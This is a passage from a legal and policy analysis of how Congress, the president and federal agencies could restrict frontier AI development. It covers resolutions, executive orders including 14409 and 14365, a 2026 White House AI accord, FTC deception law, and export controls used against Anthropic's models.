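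The Congressional Review Act of 1996 applies a similar procedure to agency rules. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, which has a limited time to disapprove them without a Senate filibuster. Disapproval also stops the agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorises it. If Congress cancelled a threshold of 10^26, the agency could not reissue it without such a law, and lawyers would argue over whether a threshold of 2 × 10^26 was substantially the same.

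Congress cancelled only one rule under the Congressional Review Act in the act's first twenty years. In 2017 and 2018 it cancelled sixteen, most of them from the Obama administration. The procedure works best just after the presidency changes parties, when the new president will sign resolutions against his predecessor's rules. Even if Democrats control Congress in January 2027, Trump will still be president. If one of his agencies loosened its controls on AI chips, they could pass a disapproval resolution with simple majorities, but they would need Republican votes to override his veto.

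A House bill would let Congress block chip licences. If it follows the procedure for arms sales, which has used joint resolutions since 1986, the president could veto a decision to block one. In 2019 both houses voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

### Section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution

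Despite its name, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 is a statute, which Congress enacted over Nixon's veto. Under section 5(c), Congress can use a concurrent resolution to require the president to withdraw forces from hostilities abroad that it has not authorised. In *Chadha*, Powell mentioned the War Powers Resolution as one of the laws containing a legislative veto and warned against assuming that every such veto was invalid.

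Critics of section 5(c) argue that an order to withdraw puts a new duty on the president, who is outside Congress. Its defenders reply that because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, a president who fights without authorisation never had the right to do so, and the order takes nothing away from him. The Supreme Court has not settled the question, though *Chadha*'s reasoning makes the section hard to defend.

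Congress protected itself in 1983 by giving joint resolutions on withdrawing troops a fast route through the Senate. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, the House passed a concurrent resolution against further hostilities with Iran by 224 votes to 194. The Senate instead chose a joint resolution, which both houses passed and Trump vetoed. The Senate fell well short of overriding the veto. Senators used a joint resolution again in January 2026 to try to end hostilities against Venezuela, according to the Congressional Record.

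Even if section 5(c) is valid, its defenders' argument would not apply to a concurrent resolution forbidding AI training. A company can train a model without permission from Congress unless a law requires that permission, so the resolution would take away a freedom the company already had.

### Resolutions on AI

In September 2020 Representatives Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a concurrent resolution on a national AI strategy. The draft, *Expressing the sense of Congress with respect to the principles* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020), opens with the standard wording of a concurrent resolution, "Resolved by the House of Representatives (the Senate concurring)". According to BPC Action's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), it calls for more research money, worker training, international cooperation, and AI that reduces bias and protects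 privacy. Hurd said in a webinar covered by MeriTalk that a resolution could be "a broader stroke" and point out a direction.

That December the House adopted the strategy as House Resolution 1250, a simple resolution that did not need the Senate's agreement. The resolution's findings cite China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The resolution did not fund any agency or order one to act. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law a few weeks later, created legal duties.

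More recent AI resolutions also state positions. A House resolution on AI policy in the Americas went to two committees the day it was introduced (Congress Docket, *Calling on the United States to champion a regional artificial intelligence strategy*, 2025). Another House resolution concerns AI in finance and housing (Bill Sponsor, *House Simple Resolution 1007*, 2026). In the Senate, Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, proposed a resolution that praises efforts to keep advanced chips from China and calls for putting American AI companies first (WGMD, *Senators Coons and Cotton Lead Bipartisan Push to Protect U.S. Dominance*).

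None of these resolutions includes a call for an AI treaty or a ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar proposed their ban in a bill. In September 2026, Senators Ben Ray Luján and Chris Van Hollen directly urged Trump to negotiate with China on standards for frontier models. A Senate resolution with the same request would have shown how many colleagues agreed with them, but Trump would still have been legally free to ignore it.

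### A select committee on AI

A resolution can help advance AI legislation by creating a committee. On 24 September, Luján asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan select committee to hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the many committees that deal with AI (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego made a similar request two weeks earlier. By late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set limits on AI quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026).

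The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposes a single AI committee for both houses in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. The paper focuses on the danger from AI systems that automate AI research, which it argues is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

Congress could create a joint committee by concurrent resolution. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the normal uses of concurrent resolutions, and Congress used one in 1992 to set up a joint committee on its own organisation. Trump could not veto the resolution, but Senate Republicans could filibuster it, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. House Democrats could create a House committee by simple resolution without Republican support.

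The committee's bills would go through the ordinary process, but Congress could promise them a quick vote, as it did in 2011 for a joint committee on reducing the deficit. Congress created that committee by statute, but the houses could make the same promise in a concurrent resolution because the promise concerns their own procedure. The 2011 committee's twelve members could not agree on a plan, so the vote never took place.

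Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders have also lobbied against a House select committee because it could take work from their own committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled one out in October. Van Hollen backed a joint committee, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* notes that past AI working groups and committees got no further than basic proposals and road maps.

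### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

Climate policy offers the best evidence that a non-binding resolution can matter. In July 1997, five months before governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a simple resolution by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. It urged the United States not to sign any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited developed countries' emissions without also requiring developing countries to act in the same period.

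The resolution could not prevent Bill Clinton's administration from signing the Kyoto Protocol in 1998. But Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate, where a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. No senator had voted against the resolution, and the protocol did not meet its conditions. George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, and the United States never joined.

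It is hard to say how much the resolution changed. The senators' objections would probably have prevented ratification of the protocol anyway, but the vote made those objections clear before the negotiations ended. The 95 senators who voted for the resolution did not all share the same view. John Kerry, who was one of them, wanted a climate treaty, and the resolution left him and every other senator free to vote for Kyoto later.

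A Senate resolution against any AI treaty that exempted China would be a credible warning, because 34 senators are enough to defeat a treaty when all 100 vote. A resolution in favour of an AI treaty would carry less weight, because the Senate cannot make the president negotiate one.

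## Executive orders and presidential pledges

A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress. If Trump signed an order imposing a cap on training compute, federal agencies would have to obey it. OpenAI and Google would have to obey it only if a statute or the Constitution gave him power over what private companies train.

### Whom an order directs

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, but it gives the president the executive power and requires him to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. He cannot use that power or carry out that duty without instructing officials. The Office of the Federal Register numbers his orders and prints them in the government's daily journal. He can dismiss most agency heads who refuse to follow a lawful order.

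A president can easily issue an order restraining the government's own AI work. Trump could tell the Departments of Defense and Energy not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, unless a statute required them to train one. He could not give the same instruction to Google's managers, because they do not work for him.

Presidents often impose rules on companies through federal contracts. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson ordered agencies to make their contractors promise not to discriminate in employment, and the requirement lasted until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Statutes limit this method. Bill Clinton tried to bar companies from large federal contracts if they permanently replaced striking workers. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), a federal appeals court struck down his order because federal labour law allowed employers to hire permanent replacements.

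Courts can also stop an agency from carrying out an executive order. In September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts temporarily blocked key parts of the new mail-ballot procedures that an executive order had required the Postal Service to adopt, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

### *Youngstown* and the compute cap

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to go on strike. President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three.

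Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorised the seizure. Black held that Truman's role as commander in chief did not let him take over private property at home to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

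Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. He sorted presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress has done:

1. **Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication.** The president then has his own constitutional powers plus whatever Congress can delegate, and a challenger will find it hard to win.
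2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president can rely only on his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where they may overlap with those of Congress. Jackson thought that the outcome here would depend more on events than on abstract theory.
3. **The action goes against what Congress has expressly or implicitly decided.** The president's power is then at its lowest, and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power over the matter that Congress cannot restrict.

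Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had set up other procedures for such disputes, and in 1947 it had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in an emergency.

The same order imposing the compute cap could fall into any of the categories, depending on Congress.

| What Congress has done | Basis for the order | Likely result for private developers |
|---|---|---|
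| Passed a statute letting the president license large training runs | The statute | Valid if the order stays within the statute |
| Passed nothing on the subject | The president's own powers over defence and foreign affairs | Probably invalid |
| Passed a statute forbidding federal training licences | A claim that Congress cannot restrict the president here | Almost certainly invalid |

In December 2026 the two sides would disagree about which category applies. Government lawyers would try to place the order in the first by citing an existing statute, most likely the Defense Production Act or the export-control laws. Developers would argue for the third, because Congress has considered limits on AI and declined to pass them. That argument is weaker than it was in 1952. In 1947 Congress rejected the seizure power while writing a law on labour disputes, whereas AI bills have mostly stalled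 in committee, which can happen for many reasons.

If the order fell into the second category, Trump would have to name a constitutional power that covers a calculation in a private data centre. He could call frontier AI a threat to national security, but Truman made a similar claim during the Korean War and lost in the Supreme Court.

The part of the cap that covers federal agencies would have a much stronger legal basis. It would be open to challenge mainly if Congress had ordered an agency to train a larger model. If Congress told the Department of Energy to train a model with 10^27 operations and funded the work, a president who then forbade the run would be in the third category, because he would be refusing to carry out a statute.

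A president can prevail even when a statute conflicts with his decision. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their place of birth in their passports. It held that only the president decides which governments and borders the United States recognises. No comparable decision gives the president sole control over computing.

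### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful models with both civilian and military uses. Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the requirement was to apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

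A company above the threshold had to report its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how it protected them from theft, and the results of its safety tests, but it did not have to ask permission. Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so he was claiming to act with Congress's authorization, which is Jackson's first category. Some critics doubted that a law written for military supply covered routine reports on AI. No court decided the question before the order was revoked.

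Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not have to hold a hearing or give developers notice. The 10^26 reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. On 23 January, he signed another order requiring officials to identify what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo anything that conflicted with the new policy.

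Biden could not have prevented Trump from revoking his AI order by declaring it permanent, since each president has the same power to issue orders as the one before. A finished regulation would have been harder to undo, because agencies usually have to go through a public procedure to repeal one. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but did not finish it before Biden left office.

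An executive order imposing the compute cap would be just as easy to reverse. If a president signed it in 2029 and lost the next election, his successor could revoke it on inauguration day, and a company that had prepared a run of 10^27 operations could start it that afternoon.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the release changed the Trump administration's approach to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that officials had briefed AI companies on a possible order and that an early draft would have made government testing mandatory. A later draft gave the government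 90 days with each model. On 2 June Trump signed a voluntary version with a 30-day limit, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

Section 1 sets out the purpose and policy. Section 2 deals mostly with the government's own computers. Among other things, it directs the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity to issue directives that a statute requires other civilian agencies to follow. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It relies on existing crimes such as computer fraud and wire fraud, because a president cannot create a federal crime by order.

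Section 3 covers frontier models. Under 3(a), officials develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". This threshold is secret, unlike the compute cap's, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its model qualifies.

Section 3(b) directs agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" ask for that decision, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those partners. The Congressional Research Service gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example of partners. The general public might get the model after the partners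 do, or not at all.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This stops an official from citing section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not forbid a licence with another basis, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) therefore overstates the clause by calling it an "explicit prohibition" on licensing. Congress could still enact the compute cap, and Trump could replace the order with a stricter one. In July the Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, so compulsory measures have continued alongside the voluntary framework.

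Section 5(b) makes the whole order subject to existing law and available money. The order told the Treasury to set up an office to coordinate software repairs, but the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for 2027 funding for it.

Under section 5(c), a standard clause in modern orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, its officials "or any other person". If officials kept a model for 45 days instead of the permitted 30, its developer could not sue under the order. The developer would need some other ground, such as a confidentiality agreement with the government. A citizen who thought a model was dangerous also could not use the order to make its developer submit to testing.

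### The charge of de facto licensing

Some critics think companies have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the framework as a de facto licensing system. In mid-October, more than two months after the deadline for designing the framework, the administration had not published it, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

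Mondaq describes the order as an attempt to get much the same result as mandatory approval through voluntary participation. Officials help decide who gets early access to a model, and the order gives no criteria for choosing. A company that declines to participate may also worry about its government contracts. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware connects his warning to Anthropic, which the Department of Defense labelled a supply chain risk shortly before the Mythos preview. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued.

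The order's defenders point to its text and to how much the White House removed from the drafts. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He said the order was meant for models with a large jump in cyber capability and would not apply to routine updates. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, welcomed the attempt to avoid mandatory licensing but warned against using the order to punish companies for political reasons.

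The defenders are right about the law, because a developer that releases a model without showing it to the government does not violate the order. Training above 10^26 operations without a licence, by contrast, would violate the compute cap. The critics' claim that developers will feel pressure to take part will be hard to judge until a large developer openly refuses. The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that major developers may decline and leave gaps in coverage. If officials retaliated against a company for refusing, section 5(c) would not block every lawsuit, because the company could sue under the Constitution or a statute instead of the order.

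### Executive Order 14365 and state AI laws

With no federal statute on frontier AI, states have passed their own. According to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as the compute cap. Trump, who regards many state laws as a burden on the industry, signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

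The order does not declare any state law void. It gives federal officials these tasks:

- The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Department of Commerce must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list are to lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allows, and agencies must consider similar conditions on other grants.
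- The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting standard for AI models.
- The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, must issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output.
- Two presidential advisers must draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws.

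Trump's advisers had to ask Congress for a bill because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties superior to state law. An executive order can displace, or pre-empt, a state law only if it rests on a valid federal power. In *Old Dominion Branch No. 496 v. Austin* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed an order on union rights for federal employees to displace part of Virginia's libel law because Congress had given the president authority over those employees. Congress has not given the president any general authority over state AI laws.

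A federal statute can pre-empt a state law. According to Crowell & Moring, a federal court in 2026 struck down a New York law that sought $75 billion from energy producers, holding that it conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act. Federal lawyers challenging a state AI law have no equivalent AI statute to cite.

The FTC has tried to find a basis for pre-empting state AI laws in its own founding act. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is pre-empted where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC's head, Alan Butler, makes the same argument about the president. Even if the FTC finalizes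 the statement, it would mainly be giving courts its view. A judge would still have to decide whether Congress meant its ban on deceptive business practices to stop states from regulating how AI models answer.

An agency likewise can add conditions to a grant only if a statute lets it. In 2017 Trump ordered officials to withhold grants from cities that refused to help with immigration enforcement, and a federal appeals court held the following year that he could not do so without authorisation from Congress. In Order 14365, he addressed this objection by asking agencies to determine whether they *may* impose conditions. Six days after Trump signed the order, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced a bill to bar the use of federal money to carry it out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

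Deadlines in an order also depend on the president's willingness to enforce them. The attorney general set up the task force on time, on 9 January 2026. The Department of Commerce missed its deadline of 11 March. Its list was still unpublished when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) discussed it, after the Justice Department joined that lawsuit in late April. The communications commission's deadline runs from the list's publication, so the delay also held up the commission's work. Order 14365 contains the same disclaimer of enforceable rights as Order 14409, so a company that wanted the list could not sue under the order to get it.

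The Colorado case was the administration's first lawsuit against a state AI law. The state's 2024 act required developers and users of AI in fields such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the act violated free speech and regulated business outside Colorado. The Justice Department joined two weeks later with a claim under the Equal Protection Clause, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The department argued that the act required some discrimination and permitted more by exempting efforts to increase diversity. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of all parties, including Colorado, because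 the legislature was expected to change the law. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, and no court ruled on the original.

A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August bans AI tools that turn pictures of real people into nude images, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI again sued on free-speech grounds, and *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had filed in support of the company. On 4 September a judge refused to block the law while the case continues. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, this was mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The company has appealed.

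The constitutional claims in these cases could have been made without Order 14365. The order provided government lawyers and made it policy to use them. It may also have encouraged Colorado to rewrite its law, although the governor had doubted that law since signing it in 2024. By late November, no federal statute had overridden state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors now wants to let states keep stricter rules.

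### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document at the White House. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text of the accord, in which the companies promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor will also assess it. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company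 fixes any problems. The companies will also meet to agree on common standards.

None of this limits how large a model a company may train. The accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, more accurately described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

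The government promised very little. Trump said afterwards that he had signed "as president", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, but the text assigns the commitments to "each of our companies". The text suggests that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law at some point, which does not oblige Trump to propose or sign a bill. He did not agree to fund the audits or punish a company that skipped them.

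On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Federal employees have to follow that order, so it had more legal force than the promises made that day about dangerous models.

Biden had obtained similar pledges three years earlier. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect their models' weights. They also promised to develop watermarks or other ways of marking AI-generated content (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The administration announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive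 order and would seek legislation. Biden issued Executive Order 14110 that October, but Congress did not turn the pledges into a statute. The pledges had never imposed a legal duty, so Trump did not need to revoke them when he revoked the order in 2025.

### Whether a broken pledge is deception

A company that breaks its promises under the accord could still face a lawsuit under consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The promise does not have to be a contract. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it, and Facebook settled. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over accusations that it had broken that settlement.

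Some of the accord's promises are too vague for such a case, because a court would struggle to decide whether a company's controls were "robust". The promise of an independent outside auditor is easier to check. If a company advertised that it followed the accord but had no such auditor, the FTC would have a plausible claim that the company had misled its customers. The company could answer that it still planned to hire an auditor and that the accord sets no deadline. It could also argue that people do not choose a chatbot because of a document signed at the White House.

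AI companies would probably also argue that the accord is political speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike tried this defence after a Californian sued over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court ruled 4–3 that the statements could count as commercial speech because Nike had aimed them partly at customers. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the issue, and the parties settled. A pledge would be easier to challenge in court if the company had repeated it in its sales material than if it had only signed it at a White House lunch.

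Private citizens cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, so a federal case would depend on the FTC, whose leaders the president appoints. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop the deception and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order. State attorneys general can sue under state consumer laws, and in some states customers can too.

If the six companies had publicly promised to train no model using more than 10^26 operations, their compliance would be easier to judge than compliance with a promise of "robust" controls. But consumer law would punish only the misleading claim, so a company that openly withdrew the promise before its next large run could train the model legally.

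## Rules and orders issued under powers Congress has delegated

Congress often sets a goal in a statute and leaves the president or an agency to work out the rules. An official with this delegated power can impose a legal duty on a private company without a new vote in Congress. The Department of Commerce did this by letter in June 2026, and Anthropic responded by switching off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide.

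### How a regulation gets the force of law

A regulation binds the public if Congress gave the agency power to make rules on the subject and the agency followed the required procedure. Such a rule has the "force and effect of law", as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), but an agency's press releases and advisory opinions don't have that force.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the usual procedure, called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and then publishes a final rule that responds to the important ones. This often takes a year or more. In some cases an agency can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before it has considered any comments.

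A regulation also binds the agency that issued it. Joseph Accardi, an Italian facing deportation, asked the Justice Department to let him stay. The attorney general's own regulations left that decision to a board's judgement, but Accardi alleged that the attorney general had already circulated a confidential list of "unsavory characters" to deport that included him. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the attorney general could not dictate the board's decisions while the regulations remained in force. Accardi won only a hearing on whether the list had influenced the board, and he later lost.

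The Accardi principle applies even to presidents. In 1973 the Justice Department issued a regulation that let the Watergate special prosecutor challenge Nixon's claims of secrecy. Nixon argued that courts could not hear a dispute between a president and his subordinate. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Court disagreed, partly because the attorney general could have revoked the regulation but had not.

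If the Department of Commerce validly adopted the compute cap as a regulation, the secretary could not grant licences using his own unpublished criteria. He would have to apply the published criteria or change them properly. He could still decline to prosecute violations.

### Three statutes

Three statutes give the executive branch most of the powers it might use against AI developers.

| | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Defense Production Act (1950), priorities and allocations |
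|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Officials decide that exports of an item threaten national security or foreign policy | The president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad | The president considers the step necessary or appropriate to promote national defence |
| Whom it reaches | Anyone who exports a controlled item, passes it to a new user abroad, or releases controlled technology to a foreign national | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest | Companies and individuals in the United States |
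| Maximum criminal penalty | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | One year in prison and a $10,000 fine |
| Expiry | None | Each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it | Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it |

The export and emergency acts also allow civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is larger.

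Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. Its regulations list items, such as advanced chips, that need a licence for particular destinations or uses. Lawfare explains that BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company without public comment. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The controls can also apply inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

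Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) mainly for sanctions. The act can apply to services as well as goods. For example, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud-based services, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* In January 2024, Commerce proposed using IEEPA to make American cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers.

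Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies fill government orders ahead of others and can allocate materials, services and facilities. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 relied on a different part of the act.

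The Defense Production Act was probably still in force in early December 2026. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress then extended most of it to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap spending act, would extend those powers to 11 December. Trump signed the spending act on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). If the signed act kept the drafted date, the powers had only days left in early December.

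A House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031. The bill would also limit the priority power to declared emergencies and disasters, so a president could use it on AI in fewer situations than now.

### The diffusion rule and the H200 decision

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS announced the AI diffusion rule. Unless an exception applied, it required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), BIS would normally refuse a licence except for 18 favoured destinations, including Japan and the United Kingdom. The rule also limited how many advanced chips could go to many countries.

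The rule used the same number as the compute cap, but like the chip-export bills, it did not restrict training inside the United States. A developer would have needed a licence only to send the weights abroad.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so it remained in the regulations for a year and a half after the agency had promised not to apply it.

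Officials can also greatly change a policy through the licences they grant. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Exporters still needed licences, and in January 2026 BIS changed its regulations to review applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. By 11 May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to Lau and colleagues. But a licence doesn't require anyone to complete a sale. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China.

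### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about two new models. Mythos 5 had strong cyber capabilities and fewer restrictions, while Fable 5 was for the general public. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not block foreign users alone on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. American customers therefore lost access to models that the letter did not forbid them to use.

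Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, lets officials set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, a BIS regulation, lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick said there was an unacceptable risk of this, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and his letter also applied to Canadians and Japanese.

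More fundamentally, using Fable is hard to treat as an export because someone who sends it a prompt receives an answer, not the model. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. If Anthropic sent the weights to a laboratory in Shanghai, that would be much easier to treat as an export, because the laboratory would have the model itself.

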